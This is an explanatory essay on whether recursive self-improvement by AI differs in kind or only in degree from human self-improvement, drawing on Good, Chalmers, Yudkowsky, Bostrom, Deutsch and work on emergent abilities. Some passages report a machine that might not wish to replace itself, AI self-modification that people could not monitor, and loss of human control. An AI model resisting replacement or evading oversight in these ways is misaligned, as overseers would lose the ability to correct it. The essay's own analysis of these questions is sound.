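# Does recursive self-improvement by AI differ in kind or only in degree from human self-improvement?

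## What recursive self-improvement is and the two answers to the question

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system increases its ability to make the next one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the phrase for a possible future in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building their successors. People also improve themselves by training, using tools and organising, and AI systems are one result. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI would only do the same thing faster and further, or would do something that people cannot do at all.

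### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a rapid and accelerating rise in machine capability that would leave human intelligence far behind.

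Good's argument skipped a step, which the philosopher David Chalmers later supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers reasons that because people design the first machine more intelligent than they are, it lies within the range of what people can design. The machine can design beyond that range, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs. Chalmers splits the whole argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will be followed by AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

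The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which needs more than Good gave it. If each machine can design a slightly better one, the improvements never end, but their total never exceeds twice the first gain if each gain is half the size of the one before. Chalmers also explicitly assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be compared between systems.

He treats the speed explosion as a separate idea. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. In theory the speed becomes infinite within four years, though physics would stop it well before that. The researchers don't become any cleverer in this scenario; they just have the same thoughts sooner. A pure speed explosion, however large, would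 therefore be a difference of degree, so anyone who claims a difference in kind needs to base it on something other than speed.

### What makes a process recursive

A recursive process takes its own output as its next input. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, gave the example of finding your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. Recursive self-improvement would mean asking an AI to make a better AI, then asking that "child" to do the same.

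Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, uses money as an example in his blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500, he has improved his income once, and his total earnings climb along a very slightly steeper straight line. If he keeps reinvesting the payments in more bonds, each gain enlarges the next and his earnings grow exponentially. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky suggests adding some money from outside and seeing whether the rate of growth changes.

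He then tried the test on computer chips, since a reader had argued that chip-making was already recursive because engineers design new chips on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, the doubling time for chips would rise from eighteen months to about nineteen. Another reader objected that hardware that old couldn't simulate a new chip. Yudkowsky, who had no inside knowledge of Intel, thought that clusters of old machines could. Next he supposed that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. If computer speed grows exponentially with the time $y$ that the engineers experience, then $dy/dt = e^y$, where $t$ is ordinary time. The solution, $y = -\ln(C - t)$, goes to infinity at a finite date $C$.

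Yudkowsky did not think this realistic, and pointed out that if the research stalls, the curve flattens too. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate that year, replied that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models usually include, and that mutually reinforcing factors need not produce accelerating growth. Hanson's objection to the equation seems right, but the example still usefully contrasts engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them.

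### The core and external resources

The core of a system is the part that does the thinking, which in a person is the brain. External resources are things that extend the core without changing it, such as notes, software, teachers, colleagues and organisations.

A pianist who practises for a year changes her core, because practice alters the connections in her brain. She still has the skill without the piano or the teacher. By contrast, someone who keeps good notes can manage far more than memory alone would allow, but loses most of that benefit without the notebook.

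The core of a present-day AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Its architecture specifies which operations feed into which. Its weights are the numbers inside those operations, often many billions of them, and they determine how the model behaves. Zittrain describes them as a model's way of "thinking".

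A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program shows the model some text, compares the model's prediction with the real continuation, and shifts each weight a tiny amount in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming skill. Further training scores the model's answers, or its success at set tasks, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

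So an AI system can improve in the pianist's way or in the notebook's way. Retraining changes the weights, and therefore the core. A scaffold, the program around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools, doesn't change the weights. It might save notes from attempts at a task and give them to the model at the next attempt. If someone deletes the notes, the model is exactly what it was before.

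Practice changes a pianist's brain, but through learning rules the brain already had, and the pianist doesn't choose which connections grow stronger. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that human brains had stayed constant while science advanced, a reader pointed out that brains rewire themselves all the time. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the rules of adaptation had stayed constant, not the connections. "Changing the core" can therefore mean either running a learning procedure or redesigning one. People run one every day, and so does ordinary retraining of a model, which makes retraining closer to practice than to redesigning how a brain learns.

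### One phrase for several processes

Good described more than one process. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine" as its successor. He worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In his 1965 paper, he wrote of machines designing better machines. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later summarized Good as saying that machines would be smart enough to make themselves smarter.

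That small change of wording is now disputed. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen says that Yudkowsky used the term narrowly in 2008, to mean a running AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Lermen's example is a model that finds its working memory too small for research and edits that memory directly. He contrasts this with AI systems that do the research which produces later models. Such systems have no special insight into their own workings. They might mostly curate data, tune parameters and improve training tasks, much as human researchers do. A system can detect that its memory is poor and still have no method for enlarging it.

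Lermen thinks a system that understood itself would get fast feedback on each change and would probably know how its own preferences were encoded, so it might be able to preserve them. A system that trains successors it does not understand would work more slowly, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. He expects rapid progress and eventual loss of human control either way. His distinction is clear and worth keeping, but his forecast that the narrow kind would very likely lead to a very fast takeoff rests on argument alone, because nobody has yet built a system that understands its own weights in this way.

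A commenter on Lermen's essay proposed a similar distinction, calling the narrow kind of recursive self-improvement introspective and the other kind extrospective. In the introspective kind, an AI observes and modifies its own thinking while it thinks. In the extrospective kind, AI systems read papers, form hypotheses and run experiments, and the model under study is separate from the model doing the studying. The commenter considered the introspective kind more dangerous because people have fewer chances to monitor a process inside a single system, but expected the distinction to blur once models learn to interpret their own internals.

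A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an easy version, such as GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch, from a hard one, in which GPT-5 changes its own architecture without losing any of its memories or goals. The hard version is perhaps impossible with neural networks. The post adds that it carries no danger of misalignment, meaning goals that diverge from the intended ones, but this is true by definition because the post stipulates that the goals survive. One commenter asked how a new version of a system differs from a successor. Another called recursive self-improvement a continuum, and cited the view that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is already an early and partial case because it writes most of the code used to improve it.

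The AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI building its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. OpenAI also uses the phrase. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) cites a December 2025 post in which the company described the phenomenon as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

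Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI who was giving his own views, offered another pair of terms in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railway. Ball regards this as the normal pattern in the history of technology and one of its most powerful forces. It is weak only in comparison with strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. (Yudkowsky used "strong recursion" in 2008 to describe the strength of a feedback loop.) Ball believes that strong recursion has never happened. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies, including in a 2026 assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, and almost none of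 strong recursion.

He says the same of people. Each generation leaves the next a larger stock of knowledge, but people do not design their children's brains to be better than their own. That is plainly true as a description, but it does not show that people never could. Good, for example, thought in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, specially bred men and women would be the main hope for an explosive development in science.

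These terms classify the same cases differently. If a model planned and carried out the training of its successor, with nobody in charge of it, using the methods human researchers use now, Ball would call that strong recursion and Anthropic would call it recursive self-improvement. Lermen would call it automated research, and it would count as easy under the forum post's definition. Ball's distinction depends on who directs the work, while Lermen's depends on whether the system understands what it is changing. A person could agree with Ball that strong recursion has not happened and still doubt that it would let AI do anything people could not do.

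### The two answers

The first answer is that the difference is one of degree. A mathematician with algebra, paper, colleagues and a computer can follow arguments that no unaided brain could hold, and each of those aids helped people make the next. Over thousands of years this process has raised human capability enormously while the brain has stayed much the same, which suggests that the brain was not the limit. If an AI discovers something, it can set the discovery out in steps, which people with enough time and good enough software can check. On this view, redesigning its own core would let an AI make discoveries sooner and with fewer resources, but people could make them too. The physicist David Deutsch gives this answer because he holds that brains and computers are both universal. The writer Ted Chiang and the AI researcher François Chollet come close to it when they argue that civilisation,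 more than any single mind, improves itself.

People who give the second answer, that the difference is one of kind, draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. All of that progress came from one brain design, which nobody could open up and rebuild, and inventing science did not change it. Yudkowsky notes that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, yet it cannot do in four years, or even a hundred, what a human does in one, because extra time does not make up for a difference in design. If such a difference separates people from chimpanzees, then a process that keeps changing the design, with each version carrying out the next redesign, could open a similar gap above people. Yudkowsky holds this answer. The writers whom Thorstad (2024) lists as defenders of the singularity hypothesis, including Good, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, defend a closely related claim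 about how far machine intelligence would surpass ours.

The answer matters for catastrophic risk because it bears on whether people could check such systems. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If the difference is one of degree, people with good tools, including older AI systems they have reason to trust, could study a proposed successor, follow the reasons for each change, and refuse it. They might still be too slow, but then slowing the process down would help. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the option to do this, by slowing or pausing development so that society and safety research can "keep up". If the difference is one of kind, a pause would help much less, since people would be approving changes they could not understand at any pace. They would have to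 settle the matter before such a system existed, or rely on guarantees that do not require following its reasoning. Zittrain compares this position to that of his dog, which does not want him to leave the house in the morning and has never worked out how to stop him. He also notes that sceptics ask whether there are any dimensions of intelligence that computers could reach and that people, as general thinkers, truly could not fathom.

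## What would count as a difference in kind

The claim that people could never fathom something an AI had found may mean that they could never have found it themselves, that they could have found it but only in a million years, or that they could not understand it even with the AI as a patient teacher. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test. Two further tests concern how a system improves and how quickly, regardless of what it can eventually do.

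### Five tests

| Test | Question | Evidence of a difference in kind | Evidence of a difference of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in principle | Can one party do something the other could never do, given unlimited time and tools? | A proof that no amount of time or equipment would let people do what an AI does | A procedure, however slow, by which people could do it |
| Reach in practice | Can one party do something the other could not do with any time and resources it could realistically have? | An AI does something that the best-funded human effort could not do in centuries | People do the same thing at greater cost |
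| Teachability | Can one party teach the other what it discovers? | People still cannot follow a discovery after the best teaching a lifetime allows | People learn it, even if slowly |
| Self-application | Does the process change the core that drives it, or only its external resources? | An AI redesigns how its own core learns, the new core does the next redesign, and people have no equivalent | The design of the core stays the same while notes, tools and organisation improve |
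| Growth law | Does capability grow at a steady percentage rate, a falling one or a rising one? | The AI's percentage rate keeps rising and people's does not | Both rates are steady or falling, and one is higher |

Asking what people could reach in principle, given unlimited time, is a very generous test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter remark that success in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work. For example, a mathematical proof might fit into 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols. Someone who could check proofs but had no idea how to find them could still find this one by trying all $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A machine checking a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$,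 so the person could find the proof in principle but not in practice. No experiment could show that people could *never* do something, even with unlimited time, so the evidence for that would have to come from mathematics.

Reach in practice is closer to what most people care about, but it depends on a budget that somebody has to choose. It also depends on a guess about how long people would have taken to solve a problem, since they tend to stop working on it once an AI has solved it.

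Finding something and learning it are different tasks, so teachability needs its own test. Most students who learn calculus could not have invented it. An AI might likewise find something that no human team would have found in ten thousand years, then explain it in an afternoon. People can also do things they can't explain, such as recognising a friend's face. As *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out, abilities do not transfer easily even from one person to another, so a failed lesson is weak evidence of a difference in kind. It also matters what people are supposed to learn, because with the right software they might check a proof line by line and rely on the result without seeing why it is true.

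Applying a process to itself doesn't guarantee any particular result. For example, programmers can run an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code, on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. If they run the faster compiler on the same source code, it produces the same machine code again, so further rounds gain nothing. The compiler has changed its own core but still can't do anything new. Conversely, an AI with fixed weights could be far more capable than people if its builders had made it that way.

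For the growth law, Bostrom has an equation, which *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) sets out:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and $R$ is its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). If outsiders supply a constant effort and $R$ stays constant, $I$ climbs in a straight line, so its percentage growth falls. If the system does the work itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, $I$ grows exponentially. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that $R$ falls in proportion as $I$ rises, the equation becomes $dI/dt = kI^2$, and its solution is

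$$I = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

With $I_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.1$ per year, exponential growth doubles $I$ roughly every seven years. Under the last equation, $I$ doubles after five years, doubles again two and a half years later, and reaches infinity at ten years. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, calls this hyperbolic growth and notes that in finite systems, frictions typically bend such a curve into an S shape long before it approaches infinity.

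*Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. This seems right, and it weakens the growth law more than the other tests, because the shape of a curve depends on its units. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and nobody has shown which of the two measures intelligence. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring something definite, such as computing speed, but then their growth law describes only computing speed. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the growth rate rises without limit while the researchers still have only thoughts that people could have had. A system could also redesign itself once, moving far out of human reach, and never improve again.

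### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

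That last phrase is circular. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives a more useful definition, in which a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people do things that other animals cannot. This definition uses the test of reach in practice and does not mention reach in principle. It also leaves open whether a quality superintelligence could teach people what it knew.

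Speed makes no difference to reach in principle, but a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person's gets through a thousand years of thinking in a year, so it can finish projects that nobody could finish in one lifetime. Collective superintelligence also extends reach in practice, mostly for work that divides into parts. In the reading-group guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Speed and the number of minds can both be multiplied by ten, but according to the guide it is much less obvious how anyone would do the same to the *quality* of an intelligence.

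Genewein and colleagues expect that quantity alone could be enough for superintelligence. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of it, even though no single system would be cleverer than a person.

Bostrom also separates direct reach from indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. *Human ≠ AGI* goes further, arguing that general AI and superintelligence are the same thing because a fully general AI could achieve all three forms. The conclusion does not follow if "achieve" includes building something else that does the work, since a team of engineers who could build a superintelligence would then already be one.

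### Choosing what to compare

Genewein and colleagues point out that if a test allows people unlimited tools, they could in theory reach any level by first building a superintelligence and then asking it to do the task. They consider this against the spirit of the comparison, so they limit the people and resources on the human side. Their definition requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. They judge that such a group could not build a superintelligence first. They also want the AI to finish faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

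Freezing technology at 2010 closes the loophole, but an AI that beats this baseline may owe some of its lead to tools people have acquired since, and experts with those tools might do just as well. The baseline only compares what the AI can do in practice with what one particular group can do, and a tenfold difference in speed is a difference of degree. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, on which a superintelligence performs about as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They set it aside partly because it could lead readers to think people would be obsolete, when someone would still have to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile. Still, this definition seems closer to what a difference in kind would mean in daily life, because it depends on whether people can still contribute any thinking.

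Whether a person's tools should count at all is an older question. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that tools can be part of a mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, so the button does work that the brain would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers would call the rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

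Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he and Inga each hear about an exhibition and decide to go, Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They count what is in the notebook as Otto's beliefs because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily, trusts what he finds there, and endorsed the information when he wrote it down. They think that the internet would fail several of these tests for most people, but that a spouse or colleague could sometimes pass.

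Clark and Chalmers argue that something detachable can be part of a person's thinking if it is reliably available. An obvious objection is that real thinking involves only what a person always carries. They grant that the brain is a portable package "of interest in its own right", but point out that brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

The result of the self-application test depends on this boundary. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then a better notebook is a better mind, and people have been redesigning parts of their own minds since they invented writing. If the core is only the brain, they have been improving their external resources. The philosopher Brie Gertler, who rejects the extended mind, argues that the dispute is more than verbal because the boundary marks off the self. For comparing people with AI, though, using the same boundary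 for both matters more than which boundary is correct. An AI agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it act through tools, and if it keeps a file of notes, that file counts as part of the agent's mind whenever Otto's notebook counts as part of his.

A fair comparison therefore sets a person against a model, a person with tools against an agent with tools, or a civilisation against an AI laboratory. Even these pairs are uneven, because a model has absorbed a great deal of human writing that a person would have to look up, and a laboratory is full of people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and thinks that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they can understand about its abilities. If researchers choose the training tasks, decide what counts as success and pick which version to keep, the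 system improving itself is the whole laboratory, including its staff.

Comparing an AI with a single person can easily make the difference between them look dramatic. *Human ≠ AGI* suggests that modern AI is already smarter than any human when performance is averaged over all possible problems, partly because one person can learn only a few fields. But a university covers many fields too. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) doubts that individual and collective intelligence can be separated at all, arguing that people became intelligent through needing to model one another. If that is right, a single unaided person is not a natural unit of comparison.

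Much of the disagreement about degree and kind depends on whether people compare an AI with a civilisation or with a brain. Those who expect a difference in kind tend to focus on the brain. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which came before his book of the same name, calls brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise argues that human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on a brain with tight limits on its cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory.

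### How a difference of degree can look like one of kind

Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 0.6% of the time, since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The three systems are hard to tell apart on a single step, yet the weakest appears unable to do the whole task and the strongest appears to have mastered it. Counting expected mistakes makes the progress look unremarkable again, because they fall from five per attempt to one and then to 0.1.

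The arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects mistakes. If the 95% system had a checking routine that corrected four mistakes out of five, its effective error rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.6% to 37%. A checklist can therefore produce the same improvement as a better core. The system could also retry the whole task. At 0.6% per attempt, it would need about 170 attempts on average, which may be practical if it can recognise when it has succeeded.

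On a longer task of 1,000 steps, the 99.9% system still succeeds more than a third of the time, while the 95% system would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$ attempts. No realistic budget covers that many, so in practice a few percentage points per step decide which system can finish the task. But if the weaker system can check each step before moving on, it repeats only the steps that went wrong and finishes after about 1,050 single-step tries. Whether a small difference in reliability grows into a difference in kind therefore depends a lot on whether anyone can check the work along the way.

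Language models have produced a real dispute of this sort. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, models perform no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, the jumps appear on measures such as exact match, which give no credit for a near miss, while the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of text improves smoothly and predictably with scale. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that when a measure has the form $x^n$, a few widely spaced results look like a sudden leap, but they look gradual when plotted as $x$. In the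 100-step task, $n$ is 100. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, which suggests that experimenters can create the effect by design.

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object that some of the smooth measures can improve when the ability they are meant to measure does not. A model can assign more probability to the right answer of a multiple-choice question without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. They raise a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, so that lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always assigns all its probability to the first option averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75.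 The second model scores better, though neither has learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues prefer to compare models by pre-training loss, roughly how badly they predict text, rather than by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, which remains even under continuous measures. It also reports a rival explanation by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that performance on modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still jumps when the measure changes.

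These objections refute the claim that every jump is an artefact, though many jumps probably are, and Genewein and colleagues say only that at least some may be. The dispute matters less for the question of kind than it first appears. A model could cross a threshold overnight and gain only a skill that every schoolchild has. Human brains evolved from the brains of earlier apes through many small changes, and if people can do things that no ape could, then a gradual process produced a difference in kind.

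### Intelligence on a single scale

Legg and Hutter's measure treats intelligence as a continuum from the start. They define it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then formally as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game or a job. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward is capped at 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum of the weighted rewards is a single number for any agent.

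An agent that acts at random scores very low on the universal intelligence measure. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it is useless in nearly every environment except chess. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, and nobody can compute the score either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) nonetheless argues that the measure is better in theory than the Turing test, because a continuous measure registers partial progress and a pass-or-fail test does not. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to place human-level AI and superintelligence on a single scale, though they expect real systems to be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

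A scale like this turns every difference into one of degree. Yet one of Legg and Hutter's examples seems to show a difference in kind. They describe a simple agent that keeps a table of what it observes, what it does and how much reward follows. They place it in a game that gives it nothing to observe and rewards it whenever its action differs from the one before. A slightly better agent, which records its last two actions, soon learns to alternate. The simple agent never does, because it has no record of what it just did. Their scores differ by only a finite amount, even though one agent can learn something the other never will. But the gap would close if the game let the simple agent write down its last action and read it back, so even here the result depends on which tools the tester allows.

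*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two problems with the formula. The score depends on the programming language used to measure the complexity of the environments, and environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A system could therefore master a complex task that no person could perform and hardly raise its score.

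## Arguments from computability and complexity

Only a mathematical proof could show that AI can do tasks that people cannot do even in principle. Computer scientists have proved many tasks impossible, but the proofs so far apply equally to AI systems and to people with pencil and paper. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues from the theory behind those proofs that people could, in principle, understand anything that any other mind could. His argument starts from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

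### Universal computers

Turing wanted an exact description of what people do when they calculate by rules. He imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, a table of rules fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. One table might add numbers, and another might sort a list.

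Turing then proved that a machine with a single fixed table can simulate every other machine. Given a tape containing a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, this universal machine follows the description and produces the same output the other machine would. For the same reason, a phone can run a chess program and then a word processor without any change to its circuits. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, provided they never run out of memory.

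There are also things that no universal machine can do. For example, no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text, and does the opposite. If H predicts that the program stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts it will do. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

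Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) points out that no growth in performance will make them decidable, so an AI a trillion times faster than today's still could not contain H. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) correctly replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems. His suggestion that quantum computers would avoid most limits of this kind is too hopeful. They are much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer can simulate one slowly, so they can't decide any problem that an ordinary computer can't.

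### Deutsch's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the physicist, asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch split his answer into hardware and software. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a universal computer.
3. People are also universal explainers, which means that they can reach any explanation that any other mind can reach.
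4. The only remaining differences between people and another mind are therefore in speed and memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as the other mind has.
6. So no mind can understand something that people could not, in principle, understand.

Only the opening step is a theorem. The claim about brains has two halves. The first is that a person with enough paper and time could run any program, including an AI. This is easy to demonstrate, because anyone who can read a table of rules and write on paper can carry out a universal machine's steps by hand. Deutsch needs only this half to argue that AI cannot exceed people's reach. The second half, that brains do nothing a computer couldn't do, matters for whether AI can match people. It rests on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The Church–Turing thesis is an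 older and weaker idea, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following rules. Yampolskiy notes that this thesis assumes a person with unlimited resources, and that researchers still disagree about whether anyone could prove it.

The claim that people are universal explainers is a conjecture. When Patel asked what could falsify the idea that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. His case for it is that the alternatives are bad explanations. One alternative is the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our brains may eventually reach their limits. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite* quotes his worry that some concepts crucial to physics may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. Deutsch answers that anyone who claims something is impossible has to explain why, as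 Turing did for undecidable problems. Otherwise people could make the same claim about anything. That demand is fair, but the lack of a good argument for a limit doesn't show that no limit exists.

Deutsch also considers whether some concepts might need special hardware that people lack. He replies that one part of the brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it. If someone were born without the part of the brain that makes love possible, such a device would let them love. But that person would then have a different brain. If "people" includes people with rebuilt brains, the conclusion is close to the claim that people could understand anything once they had become something that understands it. It also means that people might first have to change their core, and those who expect a difference in kind say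 that AI will be able to do this and people will not.

Patel pressed Deutsch on current differences between people, saying that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could if they first learned enough of the surrounding culture. He said that with so many people affected, the obstacle had to be software, meaning a person's existing ideas and interests, rather than a defect in the brain. Some of his own relatives had quickly learned languages they never expected to speak when they were forced to migrate. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate strongly, at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might be responding to some unidentified trait that the twins share.

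He may be right about many of these people. But the same explanation would fit any failure to learn, so his theory doesn't predict what a particular person will understand in a lifetime of good teaching.

Deutsch even thinks that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes already have good enough hardware and differ from people only in the program it runs. Universal hardware would then do little to limit how much minds can differ, and nothing in Turing's theorem rules out a program that is better than ours by a similar margin. To rule that out, Deutsch has to rely almost entirely on the conjecture about explainers.

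### What unlimited time and memory leave out

Suppose that an AI makes a discovery that takes $10^{18}$ steps of computation. A person who did one step a second, day and night, would need

$$\frac{10^{18}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{10}\ \text{years}$$

A person doing one step a second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to finish a computation of $10^{18}$ steps. A machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would finish it in one second. The person and the machine are equivalent in the theory of universality because the theory ignores how long a computation takes.

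More people would help only if the work could be divided. Eight billion people who split it equally and never had to wait for one another would finish in about four years. If each step depended on the result of the one before, they would still take 32 billion years.

Universality also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so without new input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Every brain and every real computer has the same limit in principle, but it makes no practical difference, because even 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shortage of working memory matters more. Someone who can keep only a few ideas in mind at once has to look up the rest on paper, and may never have two related ideas in mind together for long enough to notice the connection.

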